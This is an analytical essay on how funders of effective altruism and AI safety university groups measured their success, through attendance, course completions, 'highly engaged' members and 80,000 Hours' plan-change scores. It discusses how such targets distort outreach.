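# How funders measured student groups in effective altruism and AI safety, and what the targets did to outreach

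## Student groups, their funders and the stages members pass through

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways to help others. It has long recruited at universities through clubs run by students or recent graduates. Other student clubs focus on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm. Both kinds of club work in much the same way, and for years both depended on a few funders. The main ones were the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports and funds EA groups, and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of this outreach. The funders hope that some members will spend their careers on problems such as pandemics, factory farming, global poverty or AI risk, but they have usually had to decide within a year or so whether a club is helping to achieve that.

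### A year in a group

Organizers, the people who run a group whether or not they are paid, start the year by recruiting at the autumn activities fair. CEA's *Tabling guide and club fairs* advises putting a good part of the first semester's resources into the fair, because new students come to it looking for something to join. Some organizers also do what they call tabling, which means setting up a table with posters and free food or books in a busy part of campus. *The importance of optimizing the first few weeks of uni* gives a reason to recruit early: at Stanford, most of the highly involved members had first turned up early in the autumn of their first or second year. Results vary enormously between campuses. *Optimizing activities fairs* reports about 2,500 sign-ups for EA Oxford in autumn 2018, when many groups had trouble reaching 100.

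After the fair, groups run an introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course that usually lasts about eight weeks. Despite its name, it pays no stipend. The version at MAIA, the AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), takes two hours a week, includes free food and assumes no background in AI. Some groups have more applicants than they want. HAIST, the Harvard AI Safety Team, allows about 15 hours for reading more than 100 applications and sorting the successful applicants into small cohorts. It warns its organizers that they will probably want to be more selective than they first think.

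Organizers then meet one-on-one with the students who seem keenest, point them to internships and other openings, and encourage them to apply to conferences. In 2024, CEA counted all of this, along with the fellowship, among a group's core activities. AISST, as the Harvard group was later named, says it holds a joint weekend workshop with the MIT group every semester, mostly for members and recent graduates of the fellowship, where students have met researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The main conference series, EA Global, selects its attendees but is less selective than students tend to assume. CEA put the acceptance rate for undergraduates at about three-quarters in 2024, and at about half for undergraduates applying for the first time to the 2025 event in the San Francisco Bay Area. Organizers also often send members to 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on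 high-impact careers.

### The funnel

CEA describes all this as a funnel, a series of stages with fewer people at each one. CEA's *The funnel model* explains that the idea comes from sales, where many people have some interest in a product, fewer read up on it, fewer still buy it, and some of the buyers come back. Knowing where it loses people helps a business decide what to work on. CEA added that it was building a community, not selling anything, and that members influence one another in a way that customers seldom do.

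CEA's *The Concentric Circles model* names the stages and gives rough conditions for entering each one. Ruth, an imagined student, is 18 and has come to university to study biology. Before the fair she belongs to the "audience", the people who have not met the ideas but might like them. She stops at the stall for a free book, leaves her email address and goes to an introductory talk. She is now a "follower", someone who has spent a couple of hours on the ideas and finds them plausible but has not acted on them. She applies for the fellowship and finishes it, and an organizer meets her for coffee to ask about the readings and her plans after her degree. By the end of the winter she has spent several days on the subject and wants to act on it, which makes her a "participant".

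In her second year Ruth goes on a retreat and to EA Global, leads a fellowship cohort and spends the summer as an intern with an organization that works on pandemic preparedness. She is now a "contributor". At about this point her group would probably report her as a highly engaged member, roughly someone who cares impartially about others, thinks carefully about how to help and takes significant action. She graduates at 22 and finishes a doctorate at 27. At 28, ten years after she picked up the free book, she takes a job developing vaccines, though it isn't yet known whether the vaccines will save anyone. Because she has devoted her career to the problem, she belongs to the "core", and CEA places only the movement's leaders beyond that stage.

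Real counts show the same narrowing. CEA published the figures below for groups at the elite universities in its pilot programme and for the larger set of groups it supports more lightly.

| Students who | Pilot groups, 2024 | Pilot groups, 2025 | Other groups, 2024 | Other groups, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attended an introductory event | 205 | 638 | about 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| finished an introductory fellowship | 113 | 235 | about 650 | about 700 |
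| were highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | about 200 | about 275 |

The rows are yearly totals, so dividing one by the row above does not give a conversion rate. A highly engaged member counted in 2025 may well have attended her first event in 2023. The ratios can also mislead about performance. In the pilot groups, the number of fellowship graduates more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but it went from being equal to 55% of the number of event attendees to only 37%, because attendance at introductory events grew faster.

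Agarwalla and Khandelwal, two writers on community building, consider the funnel the most prominent model in the movement, but they think it has important limitations and proposed an alternative. CEA itself had acknowledged a basic limitation, which is that its circles measure a person's engagement with the ideas and the community rather than their impact. CEA gave the example of Bill Gates, who has probably done more good than nearly everyone in effective altruism but is outside the core.

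### Why funders look to universities

CEA made the fullest case for campus work in December 2021, when it was hiring organizers. It argued that top universities gather talented people at an age when they are working out what they care about and can still choose among many careers. Open Philanthropy had surveyed 217 people whom it expected to do unusually valuable work for the long-term future. On average, they had first heard of effective altruism or similar ideas at college age. When asked what had most helped them have an impact, they named local groups most often, and most of the credit in that category went to university groups. The four groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55% of the impact that the survey's points system assigned to all groups.

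The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Open Philanthropy chose the 217 respondents because it already thought highly of them. Their answers can show where promising people came from, but not how many other students attended the same fellowships and then did what they would have done anyway.

CEA also estimated the dollar value of an organizer's work. It assumed that a good organizer would help produce ten highly engaged graduates a year, that each would add $2 million of value annually over a 40-year career, and that future value should be discounted by 20% a year. On those assumptions, one year's work by one organizer is worth around $80 million today. CEA said the true figure would be several times lower, since some of those graduates would have done such work without a group. At a 20% discount rate, a dollar of value that arrives ten years from now counts for about 16 cents.

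Claire Zabel, who made such grants at Open Philanthropy, told CEA that she would generally advise a strong community builder to continue that work rather than take a job that would let them donate more than $500,000 a year. Views like hers may help explain why grantmakers were willing to pay students to run clubs.

### Who paid

In February 2018 CEA opened a programme of Community Building Grants for local groups, many of which had until then relied on volunteers. CEA's *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018) offered applicants between $5,000 and $100,000 for three months to a year. The interest in highly engaged members began, at least in part, as an attempt to improve on cruder measures. CEA said it would look at how deeply a group's core members understood and engaged with the ideas, and presented this as a departure from judging groups by attendance or membership.

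Funding became more concentrated in 2021. In May, CEA restricted its university grants to a list of focus universities, leaving other groups to apply elsewhere. According to CEA, 13 of the 17 groups on the list had funding for a part-time or full-time organizer by November, compared with six in the previous academic year. In December, CEA announced the Campus Specialist programme, under which it would employ organizers directly for at least two years. In the announcement, it apologized for its earlier grants, which had run for only a year at a time. Some recipients had feared for both their income and their careers if they failed to meet "certain opaque standards". CEA also admitted that it had never had a clear strategy about what university groups were trying to achieve, although it had been evaluating them for almost four years.

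Four months later, in April 2022, CEA closed the programme. CEA said that its staff had spread themselves over too many kinds of group, and that full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford had rated its support at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 for help from elsewhere. It cautioned that splitting its own services into smaller items may have lowered its score. Organizers who wanted pay now applied to Open Philanthropy's new University Organizer Fellowship, which was open to groups at any university. According to a later CEA list, the fellowship also covered snacks, retreats and banners.

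The arrangement lasted until the end of 2024, when Open Philanthropy returned the EA groups to CEA. CEA already mentored organizers and ran retreats for them, whereas Open Philanthropy's grantmakers had little contact with campuses and knew less about them. Open Philanthropy also stopped paying undergraduates for part-time organizing in any kind of group. It called the decision difficult because the stipends did some good, but they were unusual on campus, and students who were already explaining unfamiliar ideas also had to defend their pay. CEA took on the EA groups' expenses and the two remaining full-time organizers, but did not revive part-time pay.

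Open Philanthropy kept supporting AI safety groups a little longer, until it shut its university programme in 2025 and passed most of them to Kairos, a nonprofit founded the year before to bring more people into AI safety. Under its Pathfinder Fellowship, Kairos gives a group $500 to start and then funds a budget that the organizers draw up with an experienced mentor. The Community Building Grants still exist, but only for city and national groups. In 2026 CEA began moving the evaluation of those grants to EA Funds, its grantmaking arm, according to CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*.

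Much of the money behind these programmes came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It funded CEA for many years, and Kairos raised $50 million from it in 2026. The organization that judged the groups and read their reports changed more often. An EA group that began in 2019 may have reported to CEA, then to Open Philanthropy, then to CEA again, so its old figures need to be read with those changes in mind.

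### Proxies and Goodhart's law

If her group's grant lasts a year or less, it comes up for renewal while Ruth is in her first or second year, a decade before the work that would justify the money. The funder therefore needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. The funder can count the students who finished the fellowship, the highly engaged members, or the people who say they have changed their career plans.

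Kairos reported in 2026 that the most promising people in its programmes now begin to have an impact within about five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. The new estimate covers only a select group, which for Pathfinder is roughly the top 30%. Kairos also traced around 80 past participants to full-time jobs in AI safety organizations. A job is a much closer proxy for the funder's goal of safer AI than a completed course, but a person can hold a job in the field without contributing much to that goal.

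A proxy works as long as it moves with the goal. If, over several years, students who finished the fellowship went into the hoped-for careers more often than students who dropped out, a funder could reasonably treat a high completion count as a good sign. The count might not remain a good sign once organizers knew their grant depended on it.

Economists met this problem in monetary policy. To control inflation, central banks in the early 1970s began to set targets for the amount of money in circulation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far tracked incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was usually worst for the measure the country had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney that year that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once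 pressure is placed upon ..." by someone who wants to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The popular form of Goodhart's law is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it that way in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper about the auditing of British universities. School exams are a familiar example. A 40-question test can show fairly well how much mathematics a class knows, as long as nobody has prepared for those particular questions. If the school's reputation depends on the results, teachers drill the kinds of question that usually come up. Marks rise, perhaps without any gain in mathematics, and a parent who compares this year's marks with those from ten years ago will draw the wrong conclusion. Radix UK's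 *Big data* makes the same point about official targets and adds that staff don't need to fake anything, because they learn how to make the numbers look better.

Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend" to collapse, so his law is a reason to check whether a target has spoiled a measure, not proof that it has. The popular version leaves out his observation that the authority setting a target often wants to show that it has met the target, and so may ignore manipulation it sees. Similarly, a funder that has to defend its programme to its own donors would like a student group's count to be high, as would the organizer who submits it.

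## Counting attendance, course completions and highly engaged members

### Attendance

Groups can easily count attendance with a sign-in sheet, and fellowship applications are easier still because the online form adds them up. Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) reported in *Retrospective* that the 63 groups in a CEA programme for new student groups had drawn almost 4,000 people to events in a year. They added that CEA did not mainly judge groups by such totals and was wary of pushing for quantity.

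Attendance can change for reasons that have little to do with the organizers, so blaming them for a fall can be unfair. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that surveys the movement, asked student, city and national groups to estimate how many people had engaged with them in 2020. The total was 11,971, down from 14,392 the year before, although the number of groups had grown. The pandemic probably explains much of the fall.

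A group can also raise its attendance by booking a well-known speaker in place of a discussion evening, even if the audience never comes back. In the same survey, talks drew the largest crowds, while most other kinds of event averaged 20 people or fewer. CEA's recent totals count each person once, so a group can't inflate them by holding more events for the same members, but someone who came once for the food still counts.

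Application counts have the same weakness. *Joris P's quick takes* reported that fellowship applications at CEA's pilot groups averaged 32 in autumn 2024, up from 14 the year before. That is decent evidence that the groups had become better at recruiting, but little evidence of what the applicants did next. A very low count is more informative than a high one, because a group that nobody visits can't help anyone choose a career.

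### Course completions

A completion is one student finishing an introductory fellowship under the group's attendance rule. Completions take more work to record than attendance at a talk, because someone has to keep a register for about eight weeks, but they show more sustained interest.

The number of completions depends on what counts as completing the course. CEA found in 2022 that about 30% of participants in the online version dropped out, so about 70% finished. It then tried a stricter rule, under which participants had to hand in written work for any session they missed, and only 20 to 55% met it. A group that relaxed its rule would therefore report more completions even if it taught participants nothing more.

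Finishing a course also doesn't show that a student understood the material. CEA gave participants in the online introductory course a ten-question multiple-choice quiz, and 40 to 50% got at least nine right. CEA thought this showed that the course was conveying the concepts reasonably well. When student groups gave their own fellows a quiz, Joris and colleagues found that the scores were better than the baselines, but would have liked them to be higher given how easy the questions were.

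Organizers disagree about whether finishing an introductory course is a sign of promise. Lin (2021) argued in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* that the most capable students are often busy and may be the least willing to commit to eight weeks of meetings, and that the slow pace can bore students who are already excited. Lin was not sure that her own cohort had finished the course, and she thought she might have drifted away if she hadn't gone to a retreat a couple of months later. Yet she went on to help run the fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania. An organizer from the University of Chicago replied that life after college is just as hectic, so a student who keeps turning up during term may be more likely to stay involved later. Both could be right, in which case counting completions would favor persistent students and miss some of the most capable ones.

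Selecting applicants can also raise the completion rate. At Northeastern University, 17 of 25 students finished the course in spring 2024. That autumn, the group turned away five applicants and added a project, and 34 of 39 students finished. Either change might explain the improvement, but so might something else. If a group admits only already very keen students, most of them will finish, but many would have become involved anyway.

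### How many students stay

In 2022 an organizer at Tufts University wrote that only 2 to 10% of students who start an introductory fellowship engage with effective altruism afterwards. The organizer, who had just run a four-day retreat as a substitute for the fellowship, gave no data for that range and did not define engagement, so it is best read as an experienced person's impression. A few groups have published or kept figures that can be used to roughly check this range. The Yale figures below come from *Why student groups should run summer fellowships*, those for Chicago from the organizer who replied to Lin, and those for Northeastern from the group's own records.

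| Group and term | Started | Finished | Still involved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2020–21 (online) | about 15 | not given | about 2, the next academic year |
| Yale, spring 2021 | not given | 17 | 4 |
| Yale, summer 2021 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Northeastern, spring 2023 | 10 | 8 | 2, after six months |
| Northeastern, autumn 2023 | 43 | 29 | 5, after six months |
| Northeastern, spring 2024 | 25 | 17 | 2, after six months |

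Across the three Northeastern cohorts, 9 of 78 starters (about 12%) were still involved after six months. Chicago's rate was similar, in a year when only about two fellows came to more than two sessions. Yale's summer cohort had a rate of 40%, but the organizers presented it as a success. These figures suggest that 2 to 10% is a little low as an estimate of how many students stay in touch with a group, though the cohorts are small and groups that keep such records may be better run than most. The range fits better if "engage" means something more demanding than staying in touch, since the Northeastern organizer classed 7 of the same 78 students (9%) as highly engaged.

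The two Yale cohorts also show how completions can mislead. A funder that counted completions would have preferred the spring course, which 17 students completed, to the summer course, which 12 completed, but more of the summer students stayed. The organizers credited the timing, because five of the six who stayed were incoming first-years who had not yet filled their evenings with other clubs.

Continued involvement is also a flawed measure, because it takes months to observe and the result depends on when the organizer checks. At Northeastern, 18 students were still involved after three months, but half of them had left by six months. A group can also keep its graduates involved by giving them jobs. Four of Yale's summer fellows led discussions in the autumn course, and the organizers thought this helped them learn the material. It may well have helped, but Lin worried that running the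 group was becoming the default next step for students who might do more good elsewhere.

Organizers would save time if they could tell at the start who was going to stay. Yale's organizers interviewed applicants, scored them and later ranked the people they had admitted by how engaged they were. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* found correlations between −0.23 and 0.10 in four cohorts, where 1 would mean that the scores predicted the ranking perfectly and 0 that they didn't predict it at all. This is weak evidence against the interviews, because each ranking covered at most 17 people, and in some terms Yale had already turned away many of the low scorers, which makes any real relationship harder to see. For one cohort the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.75 to 0.5, so the interviews might have been useful, but Yale had no evidence that they were.

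### What "highly engaged" means

CEA set out its full definition of a highly engaged member in a 2021 update on its strategy. It has three parts, and a person must meet all of them:

- **Motive.** The person is motivated at least in part by impartial care for others, meaning care that does not depend on someone's nationality, date of birth or species except where those things matter morally.
- **Thought.** The person is thinking very carefully about how best to help.
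- **Action.** The person is taking some significant action to help, most likely through a career.

CEA said that it set "quite a high bar" for each part. It checked whether someone met the bar by interviewing them or looking for other strong evidence, such as a job at an organization with high standards and close ties to the movement. Counting people this way takes a lot of work, but the count is fairly hard to inflate. However, accepting such jobs as evidence favours people who work inside the movement. A graduate who joins a government health agency may be just as engaged, but CEA would probably have to interview her to find out.

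CEA's test varied. For its autumn 2022 programme, it just asked organizers how many of their members met the definition. According to Joris and colleagues, 27 groups answered and reported a total of 104 to 119 highly engaged members, including 55 to 66 who had become highly engaged that semester. CEA suspected organizers were overcounting. Its own "very, very rough guess" was that 15 to 25 people had become highly engaged because their group existed.

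The average group had therefore reported only about two new highly engaged members. An organizer with two clear cases and one doubtful one can honestly count all three, which increases her total by half. Joris and colleagues were "quite skeptical" of the measure for a similar reason. They wrote that the definition did not specify which actions were significant and that organizers interpreted it very differently. CEA used the measure because it wanted some way to compare groups and had nothing better at the time.

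### Looser versions

As the term spread, people changed its definition. In December 2021 a co-founder of EA Croatia used it to mean, roughly, people "who dedicate most of their energy to EA cause areas". This definition leaves out impartial motives and careful thought. It is stricter than CEA's version in one respect, since few full-time students could honestly say that most of their energy goes to anything but their degree.

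The Northeastern organizer admitted that the designation was partly discretionary, but required at least three items from a list. Some were substantial, such as changing one's major or research focus. But a student could also qualify by doing all the readings, going on a retreat and attending an outside event, which would show real interest without yet doing much to help anyone.

Rethink Priorities used a scale based on hours and actions. To reach the third of its four levels, a member must have spent at least 100 hours with the movement's ideas, and those ideas must have played a major role in a step such as choosing a degree, applying for a particular internship or volunteering six hours a week. An outsider could check much of that, but only about 60% of organizers answered the questions about their members' engagement. In *EA Survey 2019 Series*, individuals rated themselves. The top level,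 "high engagement", described people who were heavily involved in the community and used its principles in choosing careers or donations. Helping to lead a group was given as an example, so many student organizers could place themselves at that level.

CEA has also varied in how it defines highly engaged members. *Description of primary metric*, Schmidt's account of how the training organization Impact Academy assessed its fellows, attributes to CEA a definition whose third part is a significant chance of becoming a leader, thinker or philanthropist. A gifted first-year student who has done nothing yet might meet that definition but not the 2021 one. In 2026 CEA placed highly engaged members in a tier for people who are starting to take substantial action but may not yet have contributed much, and used a separate tier for those already contributing a lot. Anyone comparing counts from different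 years or groups needs to know which definition each count used.

### Hard cases

Suppose a student takes a job preventing pandemics but dislikes the phrase "effective altruist" and stops coming to meetings. She still counts under CEA's 2021 definition if her motives and reasoning fit, because it doesn't require her to accept the label or join anything, but her group may never hear about the job. She would rank near the bottom of Yale's scale, which ran from becoming the group's president down to dropping out of the course. The Yale organizers listed several reasons why the course might change someone who then left, including a dislike of the group's social atmosphere and an effect that appeared only after graduation. They still chose engagement because it was the easiest measure to use and many of their most engaged members had gone on to high-impact careers.

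An enthusiastic member with little relevant skill is almost the reverse. He comes to everything, volunteers every week and applies for every internship, but never gets one. Rethink Priorities' third level and Northeastern's list could both include him. CEA's 2021 wording is less clear, because "significant" could mean a large step for him or a large benefit to other people. An organizer who sees how hard he is trying will be tempted to read it the first way.

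A careful sceptic who takes three years to make up her mind may be doing what the second part of the definition asks for, but she isn't counted in the group's total until she acts, and by then she may have graduated. There is some evidence that measuring engagement with a group can miss students like her. According to *LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted*, applicants to the course at the London School of Economics with high writing scores later engaged less, and this result came from the scores for open-mindedness and commitment. One suggested explanation was that open-minded students preferred reading widely to getting heavily involved in the group's social life. A commenter replied that the scores might not have measured open-mindedness.

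A member who joins and then leaves counts if the funder asks for new members, but not if it asks for current ones. A group that starts the year with five highly engaged members, gains three and loses three still has five, but it can truthfully report three successes. If this happens every year, a funder that adds up the new members will see steady progress even though the group isn't growing. A member may also leave because she is busy with work the group encouraged her to do, so losing her is not always a failure.

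*SofiiaF's quick takes* raised a more awkward case. One person runs factories with poor conditions and lets them get worse to have more money to donate. Another, who cares about animal welfare, does the opposite. SofiiaF asked whether both would meet the definition. Both may be sincere, and both are taking significant action, so the definition can exclude the factory manager only if an assessor decides that he has not thought carefully enough.

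### One person, one point

Schmidt complained that the measure is "0 or 1" although impact is heavy-tailed, with a few people accounting for most of it. In a group with ten highly engaged members, for example, nine might each go on to do one unit of good and the tenth 100. If the tenth loses interest, the count falls by 10% but the group's expected good falls by 92%. Schmidt also thought the measure gave too much weight to involvement in the community and too little to doing good, and preferred a weighted score for each person's likely career.

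Still, nobody can reliably predict which of ten 20-year-olds will be the exceptional one, and a yes-or-no count leaves fewer judgements to argue over than a scale from 0 to 1,000. The count is a reasonable way to record that a group has some serious members, but it is poorly suited to deciding which of two groups is worth more.

### Commitment and competence

The simplest argument for counting highly engaged members was that the movement lacked good people, so groups should produce more highly engaged ones. *Bad omens in current community building* objected that only some kinds of talent are scarce. In a reply, Linch Zhang argued that the count measures only alignment, or how far a person shares the movement's aims, but the people who achieve most in the movement are also highly competent. Groups that select only for alignment are at best neutral about ability and at worst put able people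 off. Zhang thought the problem was smaller at selective universities, since even a below-average student at MIT is capable by most standards.

Another commenter doubted that alignment was needed at all, citing Elon Musk and CEA's own example, Bill Gates. Zhang answered that most people with great impact are outside the movement because most people are. That seems right, but it doesn't help a funder decide how much alignment is worth.

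I think Zhang's objection applies more to the looser versions than to the original. Careful thought takes some ability, and an organization with high standards has presumably tested for more before it hires someone. Going by retreats and readings doesn't test for ability in either way. There is also a little evidence that involvement is a weak guide to ability. MATS is an AI safety research fellowship that takes about 120 people at a time. Its *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* lists the number of an applicant's previous AI safety activities among several signals that only modestly predicted how applicants ranked.

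Zhang also partly defended the organizers. Most of those he or she had spoken to at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania were well aware of the difference between commitment and competence, and they tended to define their own targets as good research, jobs and ambitious new projects. Zhang suspected that people talked about "highly engaged" members because it sounded fairer, since anyone can in theory become engaged but few can become exceptionally clever.

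The sample was small and drawn from elite universities, with only one organizer from Pennsylvania, and Zhang conceded that the organizers might have had different priorities when talking to other people. Still, it suggests that some organizers were aiming for something better than a high count. But in 2022 CEA asked groups how many members met the definition, so an organizer who had spent the year helping one excellent researcher would have had to report one member.

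## Scoring career changes by size, credit and delay

An organizer who spends a year helping one excellent researcher would do better under a measure that gives more points for more valuable careers. A few organizations that advise or train people have built such a measure. They decide what counts as a career change, give each change points for the good they expect from it, and multiply by the counterfactual share, the part of the change that would not have happened without them. Then they wait to see whether the change lasts. If a law student switches to pandemic research, an evaluator might value the switch at 100 points and credit her student group with a fifth of that, or 20 points. If she goes back to law two years later, the group loses those points.

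The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours has the longest record of scoring career changes this way, and it has published many of its doubts about the results.

### What counts as a change

At first 80,000 Hours counted a plan change when someone's confidence in a career path, cause or next step had shifted by at least 20 percentage points, as long as the person credited the charity and had a plausible story about how it had helped. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reported 107 such people by December 2013. A 20-point shift is hard to measure. The charity's *New definition of a significant plan change* also acknowledged that someone who went from 80% sure of a career to completely sure technically qualified, though staff never counted such cases.

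Under the new definition, a change counts when someone tells 80,000 Hours that the charity caused them to change their intended career in a way they think will do more good. This is much easier to apply, but it relies on the person's own judgment of both the cause and the benefit. The charity's later tables put the number of changes up to the end of 2013 at 26 and then 21, down from 107. The new wording probably explains most of the drop. According to 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes*, staff had also moved some people to a later year after raising their scores, and had removed others after learning more about them.

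### Ratings from 0.1 to 1,000

In October 2015, staff at 80,000 Hours began to score each career change 0.1, 1 or 10. A typical 10 was someone who had moved to a highly effective organization, largely because of 80,000 Hours, or had begun giving such organizations more than $100,000 a year. A typical 1 had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate at least 10% of one's income, or had started a quantitative graduate degree to work on a pressing problem. People scored 0.1 had usually moved to build useful skills or contacts, without a clear aim of working on a pressing problem.

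80,000 Hours rated each career change by how much good it would add, already discounted for the chance that it would have happened anyway, so a single rating is hard to interpret. Someone rated 10 might have roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching a career worth 100, or might already be in that career but have a weaker case that 80,000 Hours helped.

By late 2017, staff thought some of the 10s were worth about ten times as much as the others. They added ratings of 100 and 1,000 and applied them to earlier years too. A typical rating of 100 went to someone who had taken a promising job in one of the charity's priority careers, such as research on AI strategy at OpenAI. The counts below and the totals on the old scale come from 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017). The last row multiplies each count by its rating.

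| Rating | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 7 | 90 | 793 | 728 | 1,618 |
| 1 | 12 | 57 | 144 | 653 | 632 | 1,498 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 95 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Points, old scale (up to 10) | 102 | 168 | 263 | 922 | 1,205 | 2,660 |
| Points, new scale (up to 1,000) | 102 | 258 | 653 | 1,192 | 2,505 | 4,710 |

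The 12 people rated 100 or more account for 2,100 of the 4,710 points, or about 45%, although they make up less than 0.4% of the 3,223 changes. One of them, rated 1,000, accounts for 21% of the points. The 1,618 people rated 0.1 make up half of the changes and 3% of the points. Someone whose rating rose may be counted twice, but removing every possible duplicate would raise the 45% by only about a point. The scale also affects the trend. Between 2016 and 2017, the total grew by 31% on the old scale and more than doubled on the new one.

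In 2018 the charity recorded ten more people at 100 points, as many as in all previous years combined (80,000 Hours, 2019). Yet its total points for the year fell by 23%, mainly because nobody new reached 1,000 points. A total that depends so heavily on one person is a poor guide to how well the staff worked that year.

This scoring would be less useful for judging a student group than for judging the charity. Among changes not rated 0.1, about one in 134 was rated 100 or more. At that rate, a group responsible for ten changes a year would wait about 13 years for its first change rated that highly. Students at a selective university might do better than the charity's readers, but a funder would still be comparing most groups by whether they had been lucky.

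### The target to triple the points

The charity called its total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes" (IASPC), and at the end of 2016 it set out to triple the yearly figure. That would have meant about 2,770 points in 2017 on the old scale. The charity dropped the target partway through the year and recorded 1,205 points for 2017.

80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* lists the target as unrealistic for several reasons. The points undervalued the best changes, the projects planned for the year were better at producing changes rated 1, and a change rated 10 took one to three years to appear. The charity had just decided that its main bottleneck was helping people who were already interested enter its priority careers. Staff who took the target seriously would instead have had reason to keep improving the introductory career guide, which produced 1s more quickly.

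From June 2017 the charity's only target was 40 new career changes rated 10, up from 19 the year before, and it recorded 50. Staff had already replaced workshops with one-to-one advice, which they found produced many more 10s per hour. The new target suited this strategy better, but it still rewarded effort spent finding changes to count. 80,000 Hours had made an extra effort to find them in the year's two best months, which had 11 and 13 new 10s, and it thought about seven a month was normal.

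### Dividing the credit

Assumptions about credit can change a result even more than the ratings do. 80,000 Hours once compared the 19 years of staff time it had used with the years of work it had influenced. If about 3,200 people each had 30 working years left and the charity took credit for all of those years, it had influenced 96,000 years of work, or about 5,000 per year of staff time. If it had only brought each career change forward by two years, the figure fell to 336 per year of staff time. Counting two years each for only the hundred people then rated 10 reduced it to 11.

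The easiest way to estimate how much credit a group deserves for a career change is to ask the person who made it. In the 2014 evaluation of 80,000 Hours, 39 people who planned to take well-paid jobs and donate much of their pay expected to give more than £2.5 million over three years. They credited 80,000 Hours with £700,000 of that, or a little over a quarter.

Even accurate answers may not add up across organizations. 80,000 Hours gave the example of Sally, who makes a career change worth 50 units. One group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour, and she would not have changed without both. Each group can claim all 50 units, so a funder that adds up their reports will count 100. If either group's help alone would have been enough, neither can claim any units. 80,000 Hours knew this was unsatisfactory but had found no better method. A student group often resembles the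 group that spent 49 hours, since it may teach someone for eight weeks and then send her to an adviser for a single call.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes, points out that someone equally good might otherwise have taken the job a participant got. In that case the programme has not added anyone to the field. Every programme in the audit that mentioned a counterfactual relied on participants' own accounts, but participants can seldom know who else would have got the job.

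In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the most valuable changes in the charity's 2018 review, in more detail than before, what they would have done without it. Some gave the charity much less credit than it had claimed in the review. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the charity's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. When staff re-examined the cases, five people formerly rated 100 or more failed the new standard.

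80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found that year. It said it had been too credulous, especially about people who already had ties to effective altruism and might have got similar help elsewhere in the community. Many members of student groups fit that description. 80,000 Hours made this error even though it had thought hard about counterfactuals and had spoken to the people with the highest ratings, so an organizer who asks a single survey question at the end of term could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

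### Replacing the points

In 2019, the charity put about one person's working year into building two replacements. For the most valuable changes, staff wrote detailed case studies and expressed the results in discounted, impact-adjusted peak years, or DIPYs. DIPYs are an estimate of how much extra work a change adds to the most important problems, measured in years at the height of a career. Years further in the future count for less.

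80,000 Hours applied a simpler test to other changes. It counted a criteria-based plan change when a person took a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. In its November 2020 review, it reported 188 of these and a net gain of 11 top changes, after adding 12 and removing one.

A person who passes the test may well have made the change anyway. In the charity's 2022 survey, 1,021 people said that the charity had increased their impact, and 266 of them passed. The number of changes that depended on the charity could range from about 80, if the chance that it made the difference was exactly 30% for each person, to nearly all 266, if that chance was close to 100%. Staff who read the answers found 19 cases especially impressive and another 69 moderately so.

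80,000 Hours was open about the weaknesses of DIPYs. The case studies took hundreds of hours, and raters often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier scores. People may have been too polite to tell the charity's staff that its advice had made little difference, so one year it had outsiders do the interviews. Readers also can't check the case studies. 80,000 Hours told a commenter that it couldn't share much of its data because the data contained personal details or came from other people's analyses.

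The old points were inconsistent too. In 2018 staff became stricter about what deserved a 10, and 80,000 Hours thought this might have lowered the count by about 20%. The number of 1s fell by nearly a quarter, mainly because staff put less effort into finding them. They had removed several survey appeals from the website, and 3,909 people filled in the impact survey, down from 6,680 the year before. Dozens of student organizers rating their own members are unlikely to agree on a standard when one small team could not keep its own consistent from one year to the next.

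### Waiting for the result

By 2019 the median delay between someone engaging with 80,000 Hours and the charity recording a plan change was two years, according to figures quoted by Schmidt. Only one plan change had been recorded within a year of the person engaging. The delay arises partly because people take time to change their minds and find new jobs, and partly because the charity takes time to hear about the change.

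The apparent cost of a career change therefore depends on when it is evaluated. In September 2017, 80,000 Hours spent $65,000 and advised 41 people. It expected this to produce about four changes rated 10 within six months and eight within 18 months. The cost per change would be roughly $16,000 if evaluated at six months and $8,100 at 18 months.

Comparisons between cohorts can mislead for the same reason. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded 1.0 points per hour of advice given in 2014–16, 0.7 for June to December 2017 and 0.3 for 2018. The charity attributed most of the decline to the newer cohorts having had less time since their advice. It had few cases to go on, and it found no clear trend when it compared recent cohorts at the same interval after advice. A funder comparing a new student group with an old one should measure both at the same interval after their members joined.

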